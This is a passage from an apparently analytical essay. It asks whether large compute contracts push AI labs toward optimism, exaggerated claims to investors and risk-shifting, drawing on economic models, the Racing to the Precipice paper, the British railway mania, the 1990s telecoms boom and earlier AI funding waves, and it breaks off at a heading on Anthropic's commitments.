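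Real-world evidence for this is limited. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. These managers were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the market, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own savings, so they probably believed what their industry was telling everyone else. But selection could also explain the result, since optimists may have been more likely to choose the job. Bénabou's other evidence about organisations comes mostly from investigations of disasters such as Enron and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which leave out companies whose optimism turned out to be right.

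### Why a lab that needs money gains from optimism

A company that needs capital has a financial reason to make optimistic claims, whether or not it has deceived itself. A lab might, for example, want to raise $50 billion by selling new shares. If investors think the existing business is worth $100 billion, they will want a third of the enlarged company. If a forecast of automated AI research persuades them that it is worth $200 billion, they will accept a fifth. A lab that needs only $10 billion would give up 9% in the first case and 5% in the second. The forecast is therefore worth more to the existing owners when the lab needs more money, and a large compute contract increases that need.

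Investors discount what companies tell them because they expect exaggeration, but companies exaggerate anyway. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that managers can keep inflating their results even when they fool nobody. If investors assume that every company inflates its results and discount them all, a company that reports accurately looks worse than it is. By the same logic, if every AI lab made bold claims, that wouldn't show that the labs expected anyone to fully believe those claims.

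A signed contract can be more persuasive than any forecast. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a signal is credible if sending it would be too costly for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. A lab that privately doubted its prospects would be foolish to promise $100 billion a year, so investors can treat the promise as some evidence of the lab's confidence. The signal is much weaker if somebody else would bear the loss, because then even a lab with doubts can afford to sign.

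US securities law restrains some claims more than others. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the S-1, the registration document, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Claims made in interviews or to private investors fall under a general ban on fraud, which requires investors to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. A company preparing to list therefore has reason to be more careful in its S-1 than in interviews.

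Forecasts are still hard to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration document isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can sue if the speaker didn't hold the opinion, or misled them by leaving out facts about its basis. A lab that misreported how much of its code AI writes would face more legal risk than one that wrongly predicted an automated researcher by 2028. The rule discourages executives from claiming what they don't believe, but they can comply by coming to believe a claim as well as by toning it down, so the law does little to restrain motivated belief.

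Reputation should also limit exaggeration, since a failed forecast will hurt a lab the next time it raises money. That works if the forecast had a date and somebody checks it. It works badly on a company that may not survive to the next round without the money, which is when the temptation to exaggerate is greatest. A lab that announces it is close to recursive self-improvement may also attract regulators or frighten its customers, and a lab with large debts is less able than most to withstand either. Economic theory therefore gives a clear reason to expect labs to exaggerate to investors, but not to every audience.

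### Risk-shifting

A commitment can also change a lab's plans while its beliefs and claims stay the same. This can happen through risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier plan because lenders, suppliers or others would bear much of the loss. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). The owners of an indebted company keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, but if it fails badly they can lose no more than their own stake.

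Consider a hypothetical lab deciding whether to sign a contract for $100 billion of compute a year. It would earn $60 billion a year to pay for the compute if AI progress is ordinary and $200 billion if progress is fast, so it would either lose $40 billion or make $100 billion. The lab thinks fast progress has a 20% chance. If it bears all the losses, it needs a chance of at least 29% to break even, so it shouldn't sign. But if it can lose at most $10 billion before it defaults and its suppliers and lenders absorb the rest, it breaks even at 9% and signs. From its decision to sign, we can infer only that it puts the chance of fast progress above 9%.

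After signing, the lab has enough staff for only one of two programmes. It can improve its products, which adds $15 billion of revenue however fast AI progresses, or it can work on automating research, which raises the probability of fast progress from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Expected profit, $ billion a year | Lab bears all losses | Lab's loss capped at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | −12 | 12 |
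| Product programme | 3 (a gain of 15) | 15 (a gain of 3) |
| Research-automation programme | 2 (a gain of 14) | 23 (a gain of 11) |

A lab that bears all its losses narrowly prefers to improve its products, but with the cap it prefers to automate research by a wide margin. The cap does not change the lab's belief that fast progress has a 20% chance without the programme, or what either programme does. The lab's preference changes because, if progress is ordinary, the whole saving from better products goes to its creditors. Better products reduce the shortfall from $40 billion to $25 billion, but the capped lab loses $10 billion either way.

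In the example, the two programmes are nearly equal for a lab that bears all its losses, so almost any protection changes which one is better. A more general measure is how much the automation programme would have to raise the chance of fast progress to be the better choice. The required increase is nearly 11 percentage points for the lab that bears all its losses and less than 3 for the capped lab.

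Creditors can anticipate this and charge more, ask for payment in advance, demand guarantees from a richer company or restrict how the lab uses its money. A supplier that also owns shares in the lab may prefer the gamble, because it would share in the gains. The cap depends on the contract terms. Executives may not want to gamble, because they would lose their jobs and control of the company in a bankruptcy. Those who fear losing the race to a rival would also fear the lab being liquidated.

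Evidence from other industries is mixed on how common risk-shifting is. Assaf Eisdorfer (2008) found signs of it in the investment decisions of financially distressed American companies. Erik Gilje (2016) found the opposite among oil and gas companies, which drilled fewer risky exploratory wells as they came closer to distress. Exploratory drilling is a fairly good analogue of speculative AI research, so Gilje's result should lower our confidence that indebted labs gamble. But a lab whose ordinary revenue can't cover its bills lacks the safe option an oil company has, which is to stop exploring and keep producing from its existing wells.

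### Compute as a complement to automated research

Even without gambling or self-deception, a lab with large compute contracts has a reason to automate research. AI research needs both ideas and chips to test them on. If automated researchers become plentiful, labs could have far more ideas than they can test. Compute would then be the scarce input, and labs with contracts would already have secured it.

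Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with an equation for the rate at which the quality of algorithms, A, improves:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute used for research, and L is the work of human and automated researchers. The parameter φ describes how past progress affects further progress, with values below 1 meaning that each further percentage improvement gets harder. λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a scaling factor. F combines the two inputs:

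F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a lab with too few chips soon gets little from hiring more researchers. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

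Suppose that γ is 0.5, the lab starts with one unit of each input, and automation multiplies its researchers by 100. With σ at 0.5, research output only doubles, an extra chip becomes almost four times as productive, and compute accounts for 99% of the value of the output. With σ at 2, output rises about thirtyfold and an extra chip becomes 5.5 times as productive, but compute accounts for only 9% of the value. The elasticity determines whether compute or researchers are the bottleneck, but more researchers make chips more productive in both cases. Automation therefore raises the value of compute that a lab has already contracted to buy, unless the additional research is worth so little that it cancels the gain.

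A lab that has already committed to a lot of compute gets more from each automated researcher than a lab without it. The first lab would therefore have good reason to put more effort into automation after signing, even if it had to bear any loss in full. Such a shift in plans would not be enough to show risk-shifting or motivated belief.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably substitutes. The first estimate, 2.58, suggests that they are. The second estimate accounted for the growth of frontier models, which made near-frontier experiments more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. That estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically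 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. They rest on 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments a lab could run never changed. That regression also has the same training figures on both sides, so its very close fit to the data isn't reassuring.

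Other researchers have assumed a value instead. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) mainly uses an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists, but says that if scientists are harder to replace, it might be best to invest more in them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats different research tasks as complements, with an elasticity below 1, and leaves out the compute needed for experiments. In that model, tasks that only people can do may slow research. If those tasks are the bottleneck in practice, a lab with too few people to do them could have more chips than it can use well.

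The elasticity also affects whether recursive self-improvement could cause an intelligence explosion without additional chips. If compute and researchers are substitutes, an explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the two are complements, φ alone must be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because an ordinary human research team would then eventually produce an explosion without any AI. So if compute is the bottleneck, a lab's contracts are its most valuable asset, but software alone is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. A lab could still expect rapid progress from adding chips every year, which would give it another reason to sign such contracts.

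### Capacity as a threat to rivals

Labs may also sign contracts to influence one another. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit analysed an established company that can build capacity before a potential rival decides whether to enter the market. Once the company has paid for the capacity, another sale is worthwhile as long as it covers the running costs. The company will therefore sell more and accept a lower price, and a rival that understands this may stay out.

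Suppose that the market price is $100 minus $1 for each unit sold, and that each unit costs $20 in capacity and $20 to produce. The rival must also pay $250 to enter. If neither company has built anything yet, each would sell 20 units and earn $400. The rival would keep $150 after its entry cost, so it enters. But if the established company has already paid for about 33 units of capacity, it will use all of it. The rival could then sell only about 13 units and earn about $178, which is less than its entry cost, so it stays out, and the established company earns about $890 instead of $400. The capacity deters the rival because the company would use it, so extra capacity that the company would never want to run wouldn't deter a rival that had done the same calculation.

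For compute, the threat depends on whether a lab could get its money back. A lab that can return chips to its supplier or rent them out at a good price will give them up if a price war makes them unprofitable to run. The threat also works only if rivals back down, whereas Patel expected a lab to match its competitor's purchases. Deterrence may still have worked on companies that never tried to train frontier models, but those companies are hard to count. Dixit's model does give labs a reason to advertise their contracts and ambitions even if no investor hears them.

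### Racing when second place means ruin

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects caution when several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

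When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin d, the most care it can take and still win is d/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between the teams. If the leader took more care, the other team would choose to overtake it by being less careful rather than lose. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can take care of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger, and so can better information about capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead it is also knows how much care it can take and still win.

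The model has only one winner and doesn't include money, but a capital commitment could fit into it in two ways. Compute that rivals can't match would increase the leader's margin and allow it to be more careful. If every lab signs similar contracts, the margin stays the same, but the loser may not be able to pay its bills. This makes losing worse, which has the same effect as more enmity.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that all teams have the same enmity, meaning that they mind losing equally. If the teams differ, how careful the leader can be without being overtaken depends on how much the follower minds losing, because the follower decides whether to cut corners to get ahead. A lab with no debts could therefore become less careful because the lab behind it was heavily in debt. Comparing each lab's conduct only with its own commitments would miss this effect.

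## What earlier technology booms show

Economists and psychologists have identified several ways a commitment could change a company's beliefs, claims or plans, but they can't say how often this happens outside models and laboratory experiments. Earlier technology booms are useful evidence because we know how they turned out. For British railways in the 1840s and American telecoms between 1996 and 2001, we have especially good records of who forecast what and whether each forecast came before or after the investment.

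### Railway shares on instalments

Britain's first modern railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. The country had about 2,000 miles of line by 1843, and Parliament, which had to approve each new railway, authorised another 8,000 miles between 1844 and 1846. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by the spring of 1850. Quinn and Turner (2020) attribute the boom partly to very low interest rates and partly to the way the new companies sold their shares.

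Investors could buy railway shares in instalments. Someone who wanted a £50 share might pay £5 at once and owe the other £45, which the company would "call" as construction went on. If a fully paid share rose to £55, the £5 stake would be worth £10. A 10% rise in the value of the railway therefore doubled the investor's money, and a 10% fall wiped it out. Campbell (2010) calculated in *Bubbles and Leverage* that by the end of 1845 shareholders in 186 new railway companies had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised, enough to build about 18 of the railways.

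The calls came mostly between 1846 and 1848. Campbell looked at 971 of them and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7%, relative to other railway shares, in the week of the call. Over five weeks the average fall was only 4.7%, so part of the initial fall was temporary, probably because investors sold shares to raise cash. Other shareholders stopped paying, more often when the next instalment was larger than the share would be worth afterwards. This suggests that some of them treated their deposit as the most they could lose, and a capped loss of this kind encourages risk-shifting. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that the instalment system also made the boom larger, because investors could finance many schemes at once.

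### Railway forecasts before and after the money

Promoters in the 1830s had to convince Parliament that their railway would have enough traffic, so they hired "traffic takers", who counted the coach passengers already travelling the route and usually assumed that a railway would carry twice as many. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that this crude method worked surprisingly well. Six railways that had forecast their revenue in 1836 earned 80% of the predicted total in 1843, and Odlyzko estimates that the traffic takers' forecasts were within 5–10% of actual revenue by about 1845. The engineers' cost estimates were much less accurate. The six lines cost twice as much as planned, so they returned 4.5% a year on the capital instead of 10.3%.

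The London and Southampton Railway is a rare case in which a company's forecasts from before and after it committed itself can be compared. Before Parliament approved the line, its promoters forecast revenue of £344,285 a year. In 1837, when construction was under way and people doubted there would be enough passengers, the directors commissioned three new studies. They chose the most flattering, added further sources of traffic and announced "the absolute certainty of an ample revenue" of at least £402,654. The line earned about £350,000 in 1845, close to the original forecast. The later forecast, made when the directors needed to reassure their shareholders, was about 15% too high. We would expect this pattern if financial commitments put pressure on companies to inflate their claims, but this is only one company and the directors may have believed their additions.

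The directors of another line, the Birmingham and Gloucester, told shareholders after opening one stretch of track that traffic, measured in passengers, had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". In 1843, with the whole line open, its revenue was only 60% of the forecast. Across the industry, railways attracted more passengers than expected, but people made shorter trips and often paid lower fares. By 1845 almost everyone, including opponents of the boom, believed that railway traffic had beaten every forecast, so investors treated the traffic takers' figures as a cautious minimum.

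Those figures had become much too high, because traffic takers counted the same passengers again for each rival line that promoters proposed. Suppose that 100 people a day travel by coach between two towns. A traffic taker would forecast 200 rail passengers. If three companies each propose a line and hire a traffic taker, their forecasts add up to 600 passengers, although the method supports only 200 in total.

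Odlyzko shows that anyone could have checked the national total of the railway revenue forecasts. Tax records implied that stagecoaches in England and Wales carried passengers about 358 million miles in 1834. Twice that mileage, at a fare of two pence a mile, would have brought in £6 million a year, and freight might have added £3 million, for a total of £9 million. The forecasts for the new and existing lines together came to at least £24 million. Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, so the check would have given too low a figure, since it ignored economic growth, but it would have shown that something was wrong with the forecasts.

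The new lines disappointed investors in several ways at once. The figures below are Odlyzko's approximate averages, except that the actual return follows from the rows above it:

| New railways of the 1840s | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Annual revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
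| Annual return on construction cost | 6–7% | 1–2.5% |

In 1846 Parliament had so many railway applications to examine that it stopped requiring its committees to report on traffic and profit. Traffic takers had disappeared by the next session. A lawyer who wrote a guide for promoters that spring approved of the change because he thought capitalists' readiness to invest had already settled the question and committees were wasting their time on it. Parliament was now relying on the judgment of investors who had relied on it to weed out bad schemes. Construction spending peaked in 1847, after the official check on demand had ended.

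Investors kept funding railways after they had lost their enthusiasm. Spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, because shareholders would rather finish a line and earn a little than abandon it and earn nothing. This may have been rational, even though it looks like escalation of commitment. If a half-built railway needs another £10,000 a mile and will then earn £600 a mile each year, finishing it returns 6% on the new money, however poor the return on the whole project.

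### What railway investors and directors believed

Investors may have been less gullible than this suggests. Odlyzko infers that they expected railway revenue to grow from £6 million in 1845 to as much as £60 million by the early 1850s, though nobody at the time wrote down such a forecast. He calculates the figure by assuming that they wanted a 10% return on the £200–400 million they were planning to invest, then adding running costs. Campbell uses share prices instead. Promoters of 85 new railways promised dividends averaging 7.9% of the money invested, but the prices investors paid at the height of the boom implied a dividend of about 5.3%, ignoring risk and the years of construction. Investors seem to have discounted the promoters' claims, as Stein's model of exaggeration predicts, but not by enough.

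*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) also challenges the idea of a collective hallucination. Campbell compared established railways with companies in other industries, week by week from 1843 to 1850. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks, but the difference vanished once he allowed for how much each company's dividends grew over the next few years. Investors had predicted short-term growth well and long-term growth badly. His finding contradicts Odlyzko's less than it first seems to, because investors can price shares consistently while relying on a forecast they should have checked.

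Company directors and promoters also risked their own money. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used the subscriber lists that Parliament published. Women and clergymen, the usual examples of naive investors, provided only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants provided 30.7%. Railway insiders invested heavily and did no better than other experienced investors. If they had knowingly been selling worthless schemes to the public, they would probably have chosen their own investments better. But subscribers initially paid only a deposit, and many could sell soon afterwards, so subscribing is weaker evidence of sincerity than holding the shares to the end would be.

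In 1849 investigators also exposed George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, for falsifying accounts and stealing from shareholders. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that such fraud hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them, since construction costs stayed high even after professional auditors arrived. Many companies used milder tricks. Shares in a new branch earned no dividends until the branch was finished, even if trains already ran on part of it. For example, a railway with 100 miles of track might be building another 200. When 250 miles were open, it could count the revenue from all of them but pay dividends only on the capital for 150. Even the *Railway Record*, the most respected railway newspaper, printed promoters' advertisements as if its own staff had written them, which we know because its editor sued a promoter who hadn't paid.

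Competition alone explains a good deal of the spending. Established railway companies built branches and bought smaller lines at high prices to keep rivals out of their territory. A shareholders' committee at one of Hudson's lines, the York and North Midland Railway, later blamed competing lines and unprofitable branches for the collapse of the railway's 10% dividend.

### What happened to the railway sceptics

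Most of the railway boom's many critics worried about the wrong thing. *The Times* asked where the money for construction would come from, which implied that the railways would be profitable if they could be finished. Odlyzko suspects that such warnings may even have encouraged investment. Critics who predicted disaster in 1844 had also lost credibility by 1845 because prices kept rising.

Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, came closest to identifying the real problem. In October 1846 he pointed out that existing railways earned about £3,000 a mile each year and paid investors about 5%. For 9,000 miles to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner made the point in about 200 words in the middle of a 25,000-word article and didn't tell investors what followed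 from it. Odlyzko found only one British editor who seems to have noticed the passage, and two American writers who understood it.

Lardner was already an outcast when he expressed his doubts about railways, and nobody punished him for them. He had eloped with a married woman in 1840 and was living in Paris, and people still laughed at him for having doubted that steamships could cross the Atlantic. Odlyzko suggests that distance helped him see clearly, which fits the far side of MacKenzie's certainty trough. But the railway's critics in the 1830s had also been outsiders, and they had been wrong. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes that decade's boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. By 1845, people had seen sceptics proved wrong and railway mileage grow tenfold in ten years, so it wasn't absurd to expect the same again.

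The enthusiasts were even right about the size of the network. They wanted to build 20,000–30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain had about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. In 1846 the politician James Morrison predicted that railways might be worth £560 million and earn £28 million a year within 20 or 30 years, and they reached both figures by 1875. An investor who agreed with Morrison could still be ruined if he owed instalments on his shares in 1847. A lab with compute bills due in 2028 would have the same problem if automated AI research did not work until 2040.

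### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent roughly $100 billion on new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. They justified this partly with the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. The claim's main source was UUNet, which ran one of the largest internet backbones and became part of the telecoms company WorldCom in 1996.

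The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had been true. Traffic on American backbones grew about a hundredfold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling every three or four months. Early in 1998, Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs found from the 1997 figures that growth had slowed to a doubling every year. It stayed near that rate, and traffic at the end of 2000 was 13 to 23 times as high as four years earlier. Doubling every 100 days would have made it about 25,000 times as high.

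People kept repeating the old figure. A US Commerce Department report used it in April 1998 and gave UUNet as the source. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, wrote that in 1999 data traffic had been doubling every 90 days (Odlyzko, *Internet growth*). In 1998 Jack Grubman, the most influential telecoms analyst on Wall Street, recommended companies that owned network capacity as good value "at any price", because nobody could predict future demand. The forecast came before most of the spending and was based on good evidence at first, but its promoters didn't revise it when the evidence changed.

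Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts here too. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, worked out that doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic by 16 million. Even 500 million users would each have had to receive 1.5 megabits a second around the clock. Most people were online through slow modems for about an hour a day and averaged about 5 kilobits a second while connected, so they received 7,200 times less data per day. But outsiders couldn't easily find out the actual total, because public statistics ended in 1995, when private companies took over the American backbone from the government and wouldn't release their own figures. Reliable figures took five years to emerge. AI labs likewise control most of the data on how much AI speeds up their research.

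UUNet's managers may not have been lying. In *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a 2010 discussion on a network engineers' mailing list, Jessica Yu recalled that the claim was about UUNet's own traffic and came from real statistics, perhaps from an unusual period. She thought it unfair to assume that anyone had deliberately misled the public. Odlyzko replied that UUNet's John Sidgmore and Mike O'Dell had mostly been talking about the capacity of their company's network, not the traffic on it. If so, the public had mistaken a statement about capacity for one about traffic. A company can double its capacity simply by spending money, so growth in capacity is poor evidence of demand, and so are an AI lab's compute contracts.

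That defence doesn't apply to everything UUNet's executives said. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase. Traffic had grown at most about 2,000-fold in the six years to the end of 2000.

WorldCom also shows how fixed payments can affect a company's claims. Expecting rapid growth, it had signed long-term leases for capacity on other companies' networks, and many of these leases required it to pay whether or not it used the capacity. When demand fell short, its executives began recording some of these running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. WorldCom announced a misstatement of $3.8 billion in June 2002 and went bankrupt the next month. The total later rose to about $11 billion. The fraud came after the commitments and concealed their cost,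 which is the order the pressure account predicts. But most telecoms companies with similar problems didn't commit fraud on this scale, so the commitments can't be the whole explanation.

Objecting to fraud inside WorldCom was riskier than questioning traffic figures from outside. Betty Vinson, an accountant, objected to the first false entries but made them because she was afraid of losing her job, and she later went to prison. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, exposed the fraud after the finance chief asked her to postpone her review. Odlyzko, who worked for a competitor, could publish his figures freely, but they had little effect on investment.

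### Loans from suppliers to their customers

Equipment makers helped pay for the telecoms boom by lending money to their own customers. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had promised about $8 billion of such financing by 2000. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that provided wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar used the money to buy equipment, and Lucent reported the sales as revenue. When Lucent refused to lend more in 2001, Winstar went bankrupt owing it about $700 million. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment before it was needed, so that Lucent could meet its sales targets.

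An ordinary lender has reason to question a borrower's forecast. Lucent gained from accepting Winstar's forecast, at least until the loans went bad, because a more cautious Winstar would have bought less equipment. Lucent's sales to Winstar also looked like evidence of demand for telecoms equipment, although Lucent had financed them itself. Chip and cloud companies that invest in AI labs and then sell to them have a similar conflict of interest, though they may still have judged the labs correctly.

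### Honest optimism and deliberate misstatement

Two booms are too few to show how often people exaggerate to get money. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast with actual traffic in the first year of operation for 210 transport projects in 14 countries, 27 of them rail and 183 road. Rail projects, excluding two outliers, attracted an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and more than nine in ten fell short. Road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast, although half the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20% in one direction or the other. Forecasts hadn't become more accurate over 30 years.

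The three researchers had already tried to distinguish mistakes from lies in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?* (2002), which covered the costs of 258 projects. They reasoned that honest technical errors should fall on both sides of the true figure and shrink as forecasters learn. But costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and the errors hadn't shrunk in 70 years. Optimism could explain why the errors were one-sided, but the researchers thought that experienced professionals would have learned to correct for it. The explanation they were left with was deliberate misstatement by people who wanted their project approved. In later work, Flyvbjerg gave more weight to optimism where there is little political or organisational pressure, and to misstatement where projects compete hard for funds.

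This argument by elimination leaves out at least one possibility. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013), Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed that selection alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose three proposed railways would each carry 100 passengers, and honest forecasters predict 60, 100 and 140. The average forecast is right, but if the government builds only the line with the highest forecast, that line will carry 29% fewer passengers than predicted. Investors who give the most money to the most optimistic AI lab would be disappointed in the same way, even if every lab were honest.

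Flyvbjerg's evidence is stronger when combined with Martin Wachs's 1980s interviews with public officials, consultants and planners involved in American transport projects. Many told Wachs that they had revised forecasts because their superiors disliked the results. If similar pressure exists at AI labs, it will probably be easier to detect by comparing successive drafts of a forecast than by measuring the final forecast's error.

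### Technologies that did not produce bubbles

*Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, compares 58 technological innovations, including some that hadn't produced a bubble in share prices, whereas historians of bubbles usually start with a crash and look for its causes. Bubbles were more likely when people were uncertain how anyone would make money from the technology and when investors could buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depended on it. An influx of inexperienced investors and a compelling story about the future also made bubbles more likely. Radio in the 1920s fits this pattern well, because nobody knew who would pay for broadcasts but investors could buy shares in the Radio Corporation of America.

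A technology that a large chemical company develops for its own factories is unlikely to produce a bubble, even if it needs a lot of capital, because nobody can buy shares in that technology alone. AI labs, by contrast, do almost nothing but AI, and recursive self-improvement both makes their possible profits more uncertain and provides the story that attracts investors. On this account, a lab would attract speculation no matter how much it owed its suppliers.

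The railway evidence doesn't fit Goldfarb and Kirsch's point about inexperienced investors, since Campbell and Turner found that such investors supplied very little of the capital. A few newcomers could still have moved prices if they were the most eager buyers. Goldfarb and Kirsch also had to judge how uncertain or compelling each technology seemed at the time, which is hard to do fairly when you know which ones crashed. The outcome they studied was share prices, which don't show whether executives believed the story.

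### Earlier waves of AI funding

Earlier promises about AI are a closer comparison for forecasts of automated AI research than forecasts of rail or internet traffic are, because they also concern whether the technology will work, not just how many people will use it. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) describes two previous periods of high expectations, from 1960 to 1975 and from 1980 to 1990. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Both periods ended in what the field calls "AI winters", when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised and funders lost trust.

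Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. They complained that hype harmed their research by making people expect or fear too much. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince funders. This is rare direct evidence of a gap between what researchers believe and what they claim. However, the sample is small, and an academic applying for a grant is in a very different position from an executive raising billions.

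Governments provided most of the money in the earlier waves, and researchers didn't have to pay it back if they failed. They still exaggerated to get the next grant, so a frontier lab with no compute contracts would probably exaggerate somewhat too.

The AI winters aren't a reliable guide to what happens next. Galanos argues that the winter metaphor wrongly suggests a natural cycle, and that AI is a collection of technologies, many of which kept improving while funding was scarce. Sceptics who expected the 2020s to repeat the pattern underestimated how capable AI systems would become.

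### What booms leave behind

The economist Carlota Perez gives a more favourable account of such booms in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution into two periods. In the first, investors hoping for quick gains pour money into new infrastructure, usually more than it can repay. In the second, which follows a crash, companies and governments spend decades putting that infrastructure to use, and the wider economy benefits. She argues that the infrastructure would have taken much longer to build without the excitement.

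Odlyzko estimates that Britain's railway boom of the 1840s cost the equivalent of $4–5 trillion in today's American economy, but he thinks it is easy to argue that the country as a whole gained. Much of the fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s was useful later, when more people had fast connections. These benefits don't show that a boom was the best way to build either network. The historian Mark Casson has argued that a better-planned British railway network could have avoided a lot of duplicated track.

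AI data centres would probably leave less behind after a crash than railways or buried cables did. A railway cutting or a buried cable can last for decades, while the chips that account for much of a data centre's cost become outdated within several years. The buildings and power connections would last longer. The public benefit doesn't help a company that has already gone bankrupt, so it doesn't reduce the pressure on executives before the crash. It might even help them justify exaggeration to themselves. A reviewer in 1841 congratulated the country on its railways while admitting that promoters had misled investors about the cost.

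### Where the comparison with AI fails

The railway and telecom booms are famous because investors lost money. A boom that paid off is easily remembered as ordinary growth, and an earlier railway boom, which was profitable in the 1830s, has almost disappeared from histories of speculation. If we look only at booms that crashed, sceptics will always seem to have been right about bold forecasts. The two cases can show that people kept making overconfident claims after committing money, but not how likely the AI companies' claims are to be wrong.

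The cases also reveal little about what people privately believed. Insiders' investments and the occasional court case are useful clues, but we can't tell whether Boyne, for instance, believed what he said about internet usage.

The most important difference is that compute may help to produce better AI, whereas railway track doesn't help anyone design better track. Better AI could then earn more from customers or use the next batch of chips more efficiently. Lardner could estimate the limit of demand for railways from what people already spent on travel, but a forecaster who judged future demand for compute from what customers pay for AI today could be much too pessimistic.

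How much this matters depends on the ratio R. If R is below 1, the gains fade out and a lab will eventually depend on ordinary customers to pay for its compute, as a railway depended on passengers. Labs could then easily repeat the traffic takers' mistake by each counting the same customers in their forecasts. If R is above 1, the railway comparison is much less useful. An executive who rejects the comparison because AI can improve itself is assuming that R is above 1, which investors need to check.

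## What the labs owe and which contract terms depend on technical progress

Whether a lab needs automated AI research to pay for its compute depends on how much it owes, when the payments are due and how easily it can cancel them. Anthropic disclosed much of this in October and November 2026, while preparing to go public. OpenAI had not published an S-1 by mid-November, so outsiders know about its contracts mostly from its suppliers, its executives' statements and leaked presentations.

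### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

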